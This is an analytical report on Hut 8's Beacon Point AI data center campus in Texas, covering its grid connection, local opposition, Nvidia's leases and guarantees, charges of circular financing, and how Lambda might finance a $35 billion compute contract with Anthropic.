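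The schedule looks tight. Hut 8 said on its August earnings call that steel had started going up in Louisiana in early June 2026, for a first hall due in the second quarter of 2027. Beacon Point's first hall is due one quarter later, so at the same pace its steel would have had to start going up around September. In June, the local television station KRIS 6 News reported that construction had no firm start date, although work on the substation had begun. Guajardo reports in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott’s audit* that Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association, a local conservation group, flew over the site in July and described crews clearing land.

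### Utility capacity and IT capacity

Beacon Point has 1,000 megawatts of utility capacity and 704 megawatts of IT capacity. The difference, 148 megawatts in each phase, covers cooling, electricity lost in transformers and power supplies, and some margin for very hot days. Cooling takes the largest share of this overhead in most data centers because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

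Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power its computers use. For Beacon Point the ratio is 500 to 352, or 1.42. Both figures are maximums, and the average ratio in operation should be lower because the cooling rarely runs at its limit. Figures from Hut 8 (2026) imply 330 megawatts of utility capacity for 245 megawatts of IT capacity in Louisiana, a ratio of 1.35, so Beacon Point has a slightly larger allowance for overhead.

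Anthropic's reported 350 megawatts is half of the campus's computing capacity. Comparing it with the one gigawatt cited in headlines, which is a different measure, makes Anthropic's share look too small, at about a third.

The redesign to Nvidia's reference plan raised the first building's IT capacity from 224 to 352 megawatts. Hut 8 made the change when the plan moved to racks that draw far more power, according to ENR's *Jacobs Expands EPCM Role With Hut 8's 1-GW Texas AI Campus*. Hut 8 and ENR both say the redesign was of the first "data hall", but 352 megawatts is the capacity of all six halls, so they must mean the whole building.

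At the current overhead, the old design's 224 megawatts of computers would have needed about 318 megawatts from the grid. If Hut 8 had already set aside 500 megawatts for the building, about 180 megawatts would have gone unused. The earlier limit was therefore probably how much equipment the building could hold and cool, unless Hut 8 meant to use the spare power in another building. A 350-megawatt contract would not have fitted in phase 1 without the redesign.

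### Which phase would serve Anthropic

Either phase is large enough for Anthropic, but no company has said which one Lambda will use. The two start dates are about nine months apart. With a six-year term that begins on delivery, Anthropic's contract would end around late 2033 if Lambda uses phase 1, or in the second half of 2034 if it uses phase 2.

Phase 1 is more likely. ENR reports that Genoot, Hut 8's chief executive, told Reuters the first lease is "take-or-pay", so the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the building. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to fill the earlier building first. Phase 1 is also the only phase that Hut 8 is known to have financed.

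The likely choice of chips is also a sign that the deal is for the building that opens in 2027, not for phase 2, which opens in 2028. Lambda will probably install Vera Rubin chips, and Nvidia should be selling their successor by the time phase 2 opens. Lambda's missed deadline also fits the earlier building, if Patience is right that it concerned a lease, because a supplier is more likely to need a lease by late 2026 for a building that opens in 2027 than for one that opens a year later.

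The best evidence that Lambda's customer will use phase 2, the second building, is the date of the building's lease. Nvidia reportedly signed it on 20 July, six weeks before the Lambda news, possibly because it knew that Lambda had a customer. But Nvidia could have promised phase 1 to Lambda and kept phase 2 for someone else, or it could give Lambda halls in both.

### A site first meant for bitcoin

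Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin, an affiliated mining company, but leased the site for AI while it was still undeveloped, so it has never been a bitcoin mine. The plan goes back to at least August 2025, nine months before the first lease, when Hut 8 announced an unnamed one-gigawatt site in Texas, according to Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings*. That site was almost certainly Beacon Point.

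On the August call, Genoot said Hut 8 had started with bitcoin because it wasn't sure the location would suit AI. A bitcoin mine can go almost anywhere with cheap electricity, since it exchanges little data with the network and its owner can switch it off when power is expensive. AI customers had been more particular about location, but Genoot said they became less so as demand grew. By then Hut 8 had the land and a way to connect to the grid.

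Hut 8's newest lease gives some idea of what a connected site is worth. Hut 8 has given American Bitcoin notice to remove about 200 megawatts of working mining capacity to make room for an AI developer. Their amended agreement includes $25 million upfront, another $25 million for the removal and up to $410.7 million in monthly payments over three years, according to secwatch.observer. These appear to be compensation from Hut 8 to American Bitcoin. If so, Hut 8 is willing to pay up to about $460 million to free the power, slightly more than the $400 million it expects to earn from the new lease each year.

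Hut 8 aims to finish that conversion about six months after announcing the lease, compared with 14 to 17 months from the first Beacon Point lease to the first hall. Hut 8 (2026) calls the conversion its first in-house AI build. At Beacon Point, as in Louisiana, it has hired the engineering company Jacobs to manage design, purchasing and construction. Jacobs is an experienced builder, but it can't shorten the wait for the substation.

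### The grid connection

AEP Texas, which owns the local power lines, has agreed to connect the full 1,000 megawatts. ENR reports that Hut 8 has paid its required contribution to the cost of new grid equipment and started building a substation. The agreement covers only the delivery of electricity, which Texas separates from its sale, so someone still has to buy the power. Press accounts don't name the seller or the price.

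The agreement is valuable because many other large electricity users are waiting for one. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests from large users for more than 200 gigawatts when ENR wrote about the project in the spring. ERCOT studied each request separately, and a new application could invalidate earlier studies in the same area and delay projects by years. ERCOT has since moved toward studying requests in batches, starting with a group called Batch Zero.

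By August the requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Developers will probably never build most of these projects, but ERCOT can't easily tell which ones they will build.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid and said none could move forward until the audit was complete. In response, ERCOT asked for permission to miss its 7 August date for announcing the qualifying Batch Zero projects, according to Warner and Thornton (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

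It is unclear whether the audit can delay Beacon Point, because Abbott's order applies to "all data centers advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process" and a project with a signed agreement may no longer count as advancing. Hut 8 welcomed the audit a week after the order. Four weeks after the order, Verma and Mohanty still gave the third quarter of 2027 for the first hall, and no reports have surfaced of the audit causing a delay. Hut 8's signed agreement probably puts it in a much better position than the projects in Batch Zero, but the audit remains the most obvious outside threat to energization in early 2027.

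Texas is also changing what large users must do once they are connected. In April an ERCOT committee recommended that data centers stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. Since October 2022, ERCOT has repeatedly recorded such sites dropping off the grid during routine faults. Losing several hundred megawatts of demand at once can unbalance the grid and make a small fault worse. The proposal exempts some projects based on date, but there is no public information on whether Beacon Point is one of them. Hut 8 says its design includes batteries to limit the site's effect on voltage.

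Hailey Miller, Hut 8's head of regulatory affairs, told KRIS 6 News that in a power emergency, homes and hospitals would get electricity well before the Beacon Point data center, which will have backup generation. The companies have not said how much of the data center's load the backup can carry. If it can't carry the full load, Anthropic could have occasional interruptions.

### Water, noise and taxes

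The site covers 525 acres of farmland near Calallen, on the edge of Corpus Christi, and some neighbors strongly oppose the project. *Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise* (Molina, June 2026) reports that residents whose homes could be just feet from the site are worried about noise, water and strain on the grid.

Water is a sensitive subject because Nueces County was already under drought restrictions when Hut 8 presented its plans. Miller promised the company would never use municipal water for cooling. It would truck in about 1.8 million gallons from outside the county and circulate the same water through sealed pipes for four to seven years. Hut 8 estimates on its project page, *Beacon Point*, that each phase will also use 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day for restrooms and sinks. Over five years that is about 18 million gallons, ten times the cooling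 supply, though Hut 8 compares the daily amount to a restaurant's.

The cooling promise is plausible because a sealed system doesn't evaporate water as a cooling tower does. But it usually needs more electricity for fans and chillers, which may account for part of the 148 megawatts of overhead in each phase.

Hut 8's assurances about noise are weaker. The company says that outside firms are studying the likely noise and that it will take measures "if necessary", but it gives no figure that neighbors could check. When it presented its plans to the Calallen school board in August, one resident objected that the site was too close to a grade school, KRIS 6 News reported. The district's superintendent, the county sheriff and the president of a local college had already given supportive statements for a Hut 8 press release.

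Hut 8 also says the project should not raise household electricity bills, because the company has paid for the equipment needed to connect the site. That protects other customers from the connection costs, but a new user of this size can still push up the market price of power. At full load, Beacon Point would add more than 1% to the state's record peak demand.

The company expects about 230 permanent jobs across both phases, and Miller predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in local tax revenue. How much the county collects will depend on any tax breaks. Hut 8 declined to tell KRIS 6 News whether it had requested or received one, and County Judge Connie Scott said the county could not have granted any because its policy was out of date at the time. However, ENR reports that county commissioners had met their lawyers in closed session on 13 May to discuss a "reinvestment zone" for Beacon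 Point. Texas counties normally create such a zone before granting a property tax break, so a tax break was at least under consideration.

Opponents have few formal ways to stop the project. The site lies outside Robstown's city limits, and KRIS 6 News reports that Hut 8 needs no city or county approval to build there. The governor's audit may give opponents more influence, because it requires developers to disclose their tax breaks, water use and noise controls. Projects that don't comply with the state's requirements can lose their connection to the grid.

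## Nvidia as investor, tenant and chip supplier

Nvidia owns shares in both Anthropic and Lambda, reportedly rents the building used for their contract, and makes the chips that will go into it. Smalera (2026) writes in *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* that such circularity has drawn attention across the year's AI infrastructure deals. The lease probably matters more than the shareholdings, which are the most familiar part of the arrangement.

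### The shares in Lambda and Anthropic

Nvidia was one of several investors in a $480 million funding round for Lambda in February 2025, but Lambda did not publish how much each paid. Lambda raised more than $1.5 billion in November 2025 in a round led by the investment firm TWG Global, and it is unclear whether Nvidia took part. Even if Nvidia had paid the full $480 million in February, that would equal only about 5% of the rent due on one Beacon Point lease.

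Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is much larger. In November 2025 Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic would use Nvidia's chips. In its results that month, Nvidia said that Anthropic would run on Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin machines.

It is unclear how much Nvidia has invested in Anthropic so far, because it committed to "up to" a set amount. Anthropic said its $30 billion funding round in February 2026 included part of the money from Nvidia and Microsoft, but didn't say how much. The notes on shareholdings in Nvidia's accounts give totals without naming Anthropic or Lambda. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. It had also promised a further $25 billion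 to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

### What Nvidia earns from the chips

Nvidia is probably involved mainly to sell chips, which helps explain why it would rent a building for another company to use. If each GPU costs $50,000 including its share of the rack, a deliberately low assumption, 80,000 GPUs would cost $4 billion. At the 74.8% gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October, its gross profit would be about $3 billion, more than five years' rent on one phase of Beacon Point.

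A $4 billion order would be a modest sale for Nvidia, about 3.5% of its $115.8 billion revenue for the October quarter. The Vera Rubin generation alone brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

### How a strong tenant helps a weaker company

A lender financing a data center wants a tenant it can trust to pay rent for the next 15 years. Hut 8 had to borrow $4.25 billion for Beacon Point before opening any halls, and Nvidia could satisfy its lenders as a tenant when Lambda could not. If the reports are right, Nvidia's lease gets Lambda a building it could not have obtained on its own credit, but leaves Nvidia with the risk that Lambda stops paying.

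Google did something similar at River Bend, Hut 8's Louisiana campus, which Anthropic is also due to use. Google agreed to pay the rent over the 15-year base term if the tenant, a neocloud called Fluidstack, does not. This kind of promise is called a backstop. Nvidia, by contrast, would owe Hut 8 the rent as the tenant, whether or not Lambda paid.

Lenders seem to have valued a lease and a backstop about equally, because Hut 8's bonds for the two campuses pay almost the same interest. But if Lambda fails, Nvidia's lease still gives it the right to the space, which it can offer to another company that uses its chips. A guarantor without that right in its contract could end up paying for a building it can't use.

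The Next Web reported in July that Google had guaranteed $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, while promoting its own AI chips as competitors to Nvidia's. This makes it hard for Nvidia to stop offering credit support, since a cloud company that can't get it from Nvidia may get it from Google.

Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of lease payments by cloud companies, over terms of five to seven years. Those companies have put $712 million, about a fifth of the exposure, into escrow (an account held by a third party) to cover part of the possible loss. It is not public whether Lambda has given any such security for Beacon Point.

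In August 2026, Nvidia made a much larger guarantee, covering up to $105 billion of lease and power payments by an OpenAI affiliate at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, a data center company majority-owned by SoftBank. The guarantees start as each of nine construction phases opens, beginning in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site "will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure", with limited exceptions. No similar clause is public for Beacon Point, but a tenant doesn't need one to choose whom to let into its building.

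### Beacon Point in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia doesn't name Beacon Point in its report for the quarter to 26 July, but one item fits it closely. Nvidia lists $20 billion of data center leases that it has signed and expects to reassign to third parties. The leases last about fifteen years and should start between its fiscal years 2028 and 2029.

The two Beacon Point leases last 15 years and total $19.6 billion, which rounds to $20 billion. The dates also match. Hut 8 plans to deliver the first hall of phase 1 in the third quarter of 2027, which falls in Nvidia's fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), and the first hall of phase 2 in the second quarter of 2028, which falls in fiscal 2029. Hut 8 announced the second lease six days before Nvidia's quarter ended.

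Rounding leaves room for less than $1 billion of other leases in the item. It is far more likely that the item consists almost entirely of Beacon Point than that Nvidia has signed other leases with nearly the same total, length and starting dates. The match is probably the best public evidence that Nvidia is Hut 8's tenant, because the figures come from Nvidia rather than unnamed sources.

The payment schedule fits slightly less well. Nvidia expects to pay $17 billion of the $20 billion after January 2031. If it paid full rent on each phase from the day that phase's first hall opened, about $16.2 billion would fall after that date. Rounding could explain the difference, as could rent that starts separately for each hall.

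The word "reassign" may be important because in an assignment, a new tenant takes over the lease itself, whereas Lambda's role in press accounts resembles a subtenant's. If Lambda took over the lease and Hut 8 released Nvidia from it, the bondholders would lose the highly rated tenant whose rent they were counting on. They would be unlikely to accept that, so Nvidia will probably remain liable under either arrangement.

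The same report shows how Beacon Point compares with everything else Nvidia has promised to pay or guarantee.

| Nvidia's obligation | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion | Memory and manufacturing for its products |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | Covering customers that default on leases and, in Ohio, power bills |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Renting capacity that cloud companies do not sell to others |
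| Cloud services | $29 billion | Computing for Nvidia's own research |
| Leases for its own use | $25 billion | Mainly engineering and testing |
| Share purchases | $25 billion | Stakes in AI developers, financiers and other private companies |
| Leases for third parties | $20 billion | Data centers to pass on to other companies |
| Capital spending | $8 billion | Equipment for engineering and manufacturing |

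Nvidia has $45 billion in leases that have not yet started, and Beacon Point appears to account for more than 40% of that. The table includes the Ohio guarantees, which Nvidia signed shortly after the quarter ended.

The table adds up to about $530 billion. Only about a fifth of that is guarantees, and more than half is for parts and manufacturing that Nvidia needs to make its own products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives the correct total in its headline but wrongly describes all of it as guarantees.

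By late October, supply commitments alone had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That is only about $10 billion more than the July total, even though supply commitments had grown by $111 billion, so the new total probably leaves out the guarantees. If so, all other commitments grew only from $143 billion to about $150 billion, and Nvidia was adding to its orders from suppliers much faster than to its support for customers.

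### The revenue-sharing program

In early July 2026 Nvidia introduced a program that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* calls the AI Compute Partnership. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent the resulting capacity. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take the capacity back and sell it to that customer, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. If the deal meets certain criteria, Nvidia also gets a share of what the other customer pays.

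The promise guarantees the cloud company a minimum price. For example, Nvidia might agree to rent a block of machines for $100 million a year. If an AI startup offers $130 million, the cloud company rents the machines to the startup, and Nvidia pays nothing and may collect part of the $130 million. If nobody else wants the machines, Nvidia pays the $100 million. A bank can therefore lend against the $100 million without judging whether the startup will survive. The $36 billion of AI cloud agreements in Nvidia's July report work this way, and the first payments fall in fiscal 2028.

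On 27 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals the week before. According to IT之家's summary of the report, *规避反垄断审查，消息称英伟达暂停与多家AI公司的收益分成协议* (2026), some Nvidia employees had told current and prospective customers that the program might invite antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia had required some cloud companies to rent out its chips only to customers it approved, and it preferred the capacity to be split among many small AI startups rather than sold to one large buyer.

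This understandably worried people inside the company, because competition authorities tend to scrutinize a market's leading supplier when it decides whom its customers may sell to. The revenue share adds to the problem by giving Nvidia a reason to favor customers that pay more.

Nvidia disputed the report the next day. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". That does not contradict the Journal, which had reported only a pause in some transactions. *Nvidia pausiert Finanzierungsprogramm für Cloud-Kunden* (2026), by the Austrian news agency APA, also describes a temporary stop to parts of the program.

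No relaunch, cancellation or antitrust case over the program has surfaced since. Nvidia's other commitments grew slowly between July and October, which would fit a pause, but this is weak evidence because the total mixes several kinds of obligation. Sales to this group of customers have not suffered so far. Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises was $47.5 billion in the October quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, though many of those customers would have placed their orders before the pause.

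The Lambda contract doesn't appear to be part of the program. Nvidia reports its leases for third parties separately from its AI cloud agreements, and Anthropic is the kind of single large buyer that Nvidia reportedly wanted to avoid. Nvidia may still take a share of Lambda's revenue at Beacon Point, since the terms between the two companies are not public.

Nvidia is also trying to get other companies to finance AI infrastructure. In its results for the July quarter, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital over time. The partners had not yet signed final agreements. If they do, outside investors could decide which data centers to lend to, and Nvidia would have less need to support other companies' borrowing with its own credit.

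### The charge of circular financing

The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) links the reported pause to investors' scrutiny of circular financing, in which a supplier's funding helps its customers buy its products. Critics argue that Nvidia's customers could not buy as many chips without its help, so its sales overstate independent demand. They also argue that trouble at one of the companies would spread to the rest.

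Nvidia funds its customers. In November 2025, responding to criticism from the investor Michael Burry, it told analysts that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. The usual defense of this funding, that the sums are small compared with Nvidia's sales, has since become weaker. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies equaled about 24% of its revenue, compared with 1.4% a year earlier, though some of that money probably went to suppliers and other partners rather than customers.

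In some deals, Nvidia receives shares in return for its help. The Next Web reports that Nvidia took a $2.1 billion warrant, a right to buy shares, in the cloud company IREN as part of a five-gigawatt agreement. Such a deal costs Nvidia little cash at first but ties its fortunes to its customer's.

Nvidia invested too little in Lambda to pay for the chips at Beacon Point. Lambda's entire February 2025 funding round would have covered only about an eighth of a $4 billion order. Most of Nvidia's support comes from its lease on one phase, which is worth $9.8 billion, about twenty times that round.

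It is harder to show that customers would buy less computing without Nvidia. Lambda almost certainly could not have secured Beacon Point alone. Nvidia calls obtaining land, power and buildings a "critical phase" of the AI buildout and says it helps selected customers do this. But Anthropic would probably have rented the capacity from someone else. It had agreed to the Nscale contract five days before the Lambda news, and it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

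Nvidia's support may therefore affect whose chips Anthropic uses more than how much computing it buys. If so, the lease is closer to a discount than to a fake sale, because Nvidia takes on some risk to win an order that might otherwise have gone to a competitor. The exclusivity clause in Ohio supports this reading. Such a discount can raise competition concerns, but it doesn't mean that nobody wants the computing.

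Some evidence suggests that Nvidia's sales increasingly depend on the customers it supports. Its revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises grew by 195% in the year to the October quarter, while its revenue from the largest cloud and internet companies grew by about 71%. The first group's share of data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. This growth is consistent with the critics' view, but also with AI developers needing more capacity than the largest clouds could supply.

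A better test is where the money ultimately comes from. Anthropic earns its revenue from people and businesses that pay to use Claude, and that revenue had passed an annual rate of $30 billion earlier in the year, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's full $10 billion would cover less than two years of the Lambda contract, and only about 3% of the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not started by 30 June. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and from other investors and lenders.

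This answers much, but not all, of the charge about independent demand. The Next Web also points out that Anthropic's revenue has not yet reached the scale its contracts assume. Chip sales for Beacon Point in 2027 will be based on a forecast of what Anthropic's customers will want until 2033. If that forecast is too high, Nvidia will have sold more chips than demand justified, even though Anthropic never relied on Nvidia for most of its money.

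Demand for Nvidia's chips is least independent of Nvidia when the company rents back chips it has sold, as it agreed to do with about 10,000 of Lambda's. Nvidia's cloud service and AI cloud agreements total $65 billion. The largest yearly amount is $15 billion in fiscal 2029, though Nvidia will owe less if other customers take the capacity. That $15 billion is about 3.5% of its annual data center revenue at the October quarter's pace. Rentals on this scale could inflate Nvidia's sales slightly, but they can't explain why revenue doubled in a year.

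### How trouble at one company could spread

If Anthropic stopped paying Lambda, Lambda would lose its income from Beacon Point and might be unable to pay Nvidia for the space or its lenders for the chips. Nvidia would still owe rent to its landlord, Hut 8, under the lease, so Nvidia would bear the loss from any rent Lambda missed, and Hut 8 could keep paying its bondholders.

Nvidia could easily afford that loss on its own. The first year's rent for one Beacon Point lease is about $527 million. Nvidia earned more than that in an average day of the October quarter, when its net income was $65.3 billion. At the end of July, it held about $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities.

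A general fall in demand for AI would be much more dangerous, because several cloud companies might default at about the same time. Nvidia would then have to pay for rent, guarantees and unwanted capacity while selling fewer chips. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, which summarizes an article by the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research, similarly says that Nvidia's strategy secures demand, power and customers but increases its exposure to partners that may not be able to pay.

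Nvidia's supply commitments might be a bigger problem than its support for customers. They totaled $390 billion by late October, and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule only some of them. It would face this risk even if every customer paid in cash and it had never signed a lease for anyone.

Anthropic, as a customer, is exposed to the same chain. The Next Web observes that most of Anthropic's suppliers use Nvidia chips in buildings that Nvidia helped to secure. Having many suppliers protects Anthropic if only Lambda runs into difficulty, but it would help much less if Nvidia had to reduce its support for all of them at once.

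### The comparison with telecom suppliers

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers that lent money to their customers in the late 1990s. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that used its equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Many similar companies failed around the same time, and Lucent lost loans and future sales.

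Nvidia's commitments are at least as large relative to revenue as Lucent's were. Its AI cloud agreements, leases for third parties, promised share purchases and guarantees total $189.5 billion, or about half of annual revenue at the July quarter's pace. Without the guarantees for OpenAI at the Ohio campus, the total is 22% of annual revenue, close to Lucent's level. The comparison therefore depends heavily on those guarantees, none of which takes effect before fiscal 2029.

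Nvidia's profits, however, could absorb losses far better than Lucent's could. Its $189.5 billion of support equals about nine months of net income at the October rate. Nvidia would also be unlikely to lose the full amount. When Winstar failed, Lucent was left with a claim on a bankrupt company. If Lambda failed, Nvidia could rent the building to someone else, though perhaps at a lower rent in a slump.

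Demand is also better established than it was for many telecom networks. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than customers needed at the time, and much of it sat unused for years. Lambda already has a buyer for about 350 megawatts before Hut 8 has finished the building, although Anthropic has disclosed that it can cancel, which limits this advantage.

Much of the unused fiber was still valuable when internet traffic caught up with it years later, but the chips at Beacon Point are unlikely to hold their value that long. If demand collapsed, Nvidia would be left with the lease on the building and its grid connection, which should last longer, and whoever had paid for the chips would own machines that were quickly losing value.

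## Lambda's costs and who bears the risk

Lambda will probably own the chips at Beacon Point, and they will be by far its largest cost. It also has to pay for the building, electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic's $35 billion should comfortably cover all of this, but Anthropic will pay it over six years, and Lambda needs most of the money for the chips at the start.

### What Lambda has to pay for

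Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that rate, the chips and networking for 350 megawatts would cost about $12.3 billion. He was speaking before Rubin went on sale, and said later that year that Nvidia's share would probably rise with that generation.

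It is also unclear whether his gigawatt means the power for the computers or for the whole site. Phase 1 of Beacon Point can draw 500 megawatts from the grid, so the bill would be $17.5 billion if he meant the whole site. But if the building holds 80,000 to 110,000 GPUs, even the lower estimate of $12.3 billion is more than $110,000 per GPU, including its share of racks and networking. The higher estimate therefore looks like an upper limit, and the lower one is the better guess.

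| Cost over six years | With the lower chip bill | With the higher chip bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | $12.3 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Interest | $3.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Access to the building | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Left for everything else, including profit | $14.9 billion | $8.4 billion |

The interest figure is based on Lambda borrowing the full price of the chips at 6.78%, the rate on a loan it closed in October, and repaying it in equal yearly installments. The building cost is the rent Nvidia pays Hut 8, on the assumption that Nvidia charges Lambda the same amount. The electricity cost is based on a price of $50 per megawatt-hour and use of the full 500 megawatts, on the assumption that Lambda pays the bill.

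Staff will cost very little by comparison. Half of the campus's 230 expected jobs, at an assumed $200,000 each, would come to $23 million a year. Repairs, insurance and taxes could cost much more, and Nvidia may add a margin to the rent. But the contract should be very profitable if the building opens on time and Anthropic stays. A surplus of $14.9 billion would be 43% of the price, which is high enough to suggest that the actual chip cost is between the two estimates.

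### How the bill compares with Lambda's size

The lower chip bill is about eight times Lambda's annual revenue, which the company expected to exceed $1.5 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元* (2026). It is also roughly what Lambda was worth in August, when it was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more.

By October the planned funding round had grown to as much as $4 billion, led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue, at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. 金融界's *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026) adds that Lambda intends to list its shares in 2027. It is unclear whether the round has closed.

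金融界 also reports that Lambda's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. The $35 billion increase equals the value of the Anthropic contract, so Anthropic, which has a right to cancel, accounts for 70% of the backlog. Investors seem to have considered this risk, because the valuation under discussion rose by only about a fifth while the backlog more than tripled, but some of them may already have known about the contract in August.

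Lambda had borrowed heavily for other customers by then. In May it enlarged a general credit facility from $275 million to $1 billion (Lambda, 2026), and in August it borrowed $926 million to buy chips for a single customer. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of about $1 billion more in private debt, for chips that Microsoft will lease.

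On 1 October, Lambda closed a $1.008 billion loan. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) says the loan will pay for three projects for two customers. It may be the private debt that Bloomberg reported five weeks earlier, since the amounts are nearly the same and Lambda aimed both at institutional investors. Lambda's new borrowing capacity for the year is therefore about $2.7 billion if they are the same loan, or $3.7 billion if they are separate.

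None of that money appears to be for Beacon Point. Lambda can use the general credit facility for chips, but even the full $1 billion would pay for less than a tenth of them.

Nscale also signed with Anthropic before it had the money. It has no binding financing commitments for its $44.6 billion contract, according to 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Nscale wrote in its prospectus, "We will require additional capital to fund our business", as quoted by Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. A neocloud's costs can far exceed its income. Nscale's loss over six months was about seven times its revenue for the period, according to Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*.

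### How lenders advance money against chips

Chips are poor security for a loan because they lose value quickly. A lender will accept them more readily if a reliable customer has already agreed to rent them for years. The rent can then repay the loan, and the lender needs the chips only if the customer stops paying.

For its August loan, Lambda used a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to hold one project's assets and debts. The lenders have a claim on the servers and the revenue from them. Lambda describes the customer only as "investment-grade", but *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026) says the loan funds a contract with Nvidia, citing Bloomberg. Nvidia is also Lambda's largest customer, through its agreements to rent back chips.

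Lambda must repay the whole loan in stages by the end of 2030. 中财网's *英伟达AI云伙伴Lambda发行逾9亿杠杆贷款* (2026) notes that this spares lenders refinancing risk, the danger that a borrower cannot find a new loan to cover a large final payment. That danger is greater with chips than with buildings, because a new lender in 2030 would be evaluating four-year-old hardware.

Investors offered to lend Lambda nearly $2 billion, about twice what it wanted. The interest rate fell from as much as 3.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for dollar loans, to 3 points above it. Lambda (2026) reports that Moody's rated the loan Baa2, the same grade as Hut 8's notes for Beacon Point.

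The October loan further protects lenders by releasing money only as each cluster of machines goes into service. Global Data Center Hub points out that Lambda therefore carries the risk of late parts, power or wiring. Lambda must find other money to get each cluster running, and any delay to a cluster also delays the loan money for it.

If Lambda financed Beacon Point the same way, it could equip the building's six halls one at a time so that it needed less cash at once. Chips for one hall would cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Lambda could buy the first set with its own money or a short-term loan, draw on the long-term loan once the hall was running, and use that cash for the next hall. A $4 billion share sale would be enough to start, but Lambda would need much more if two or three halls opened close together.

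Anthropic's contract will be harder to borrow against than Nvidia's or Microsoft's. Both of Lambda's large chip loans with published terms rely on customers with investment-grade ratings, and lenders may not put Anthropic in that group. In May, CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two big customers below investment grade, at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR. At that rate, the first year's interest on a $12.3 billion loan would be about $185 million more than at Lambda's August rate.

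Lenders have already made a GPU-backed loan on roughly the scale Lambda needs, so the size of the financing is less of an obstacle than it looks. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March, in what Latham & Watkins (2026) describe as the first investment-grade loan backed by GPUs.

Anthropic's right to cancel is a bigger problem. A bank would be reluctant to lend $12 billion against payments that the customer can stop, so Anthropic will probably have to waive the right before Lambda can borrow on good terms. Nvidia could also guarantee the loan, but there has been no report of that.

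### Six years of revenue and fifteen years of rent

Anthropic's contract is due to run for six years and Nvidia's lease for fifteen. If both start at the same time, about $3.4 billion of the base rent on one phase falls within Anthropic's term and $6.4 billion after it ends.

Nvidia owes Hut 8 that $6.4 billion but may have passed some or all of the obligation to Lambda. The amount depends on the length of Lambda's sublease, which neither company has disclosed. After a six-year sublease, Nvidia would have to find the next occupant. Under a fifteen-year sublease, Lambda would owe rent for nine years without a customer, and Nvidia would have to pay whatever Lambda couldn't.

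Nvidia says in its accounts that it expects to "reassign" its fifteen-year leases to third parties. This suggests that the third parties would take on the full term, but Nvidia could also mean a series of shorter subleases.

The nine extra years could also be valuable. If sites with a grid connection are still scarce in 2033, whoever controls the space could fill it again at a profit, because rent is a small part of the price of computing. Doing so would require another set of chips, which would benefit Nvidia.

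### If the building is nine months late

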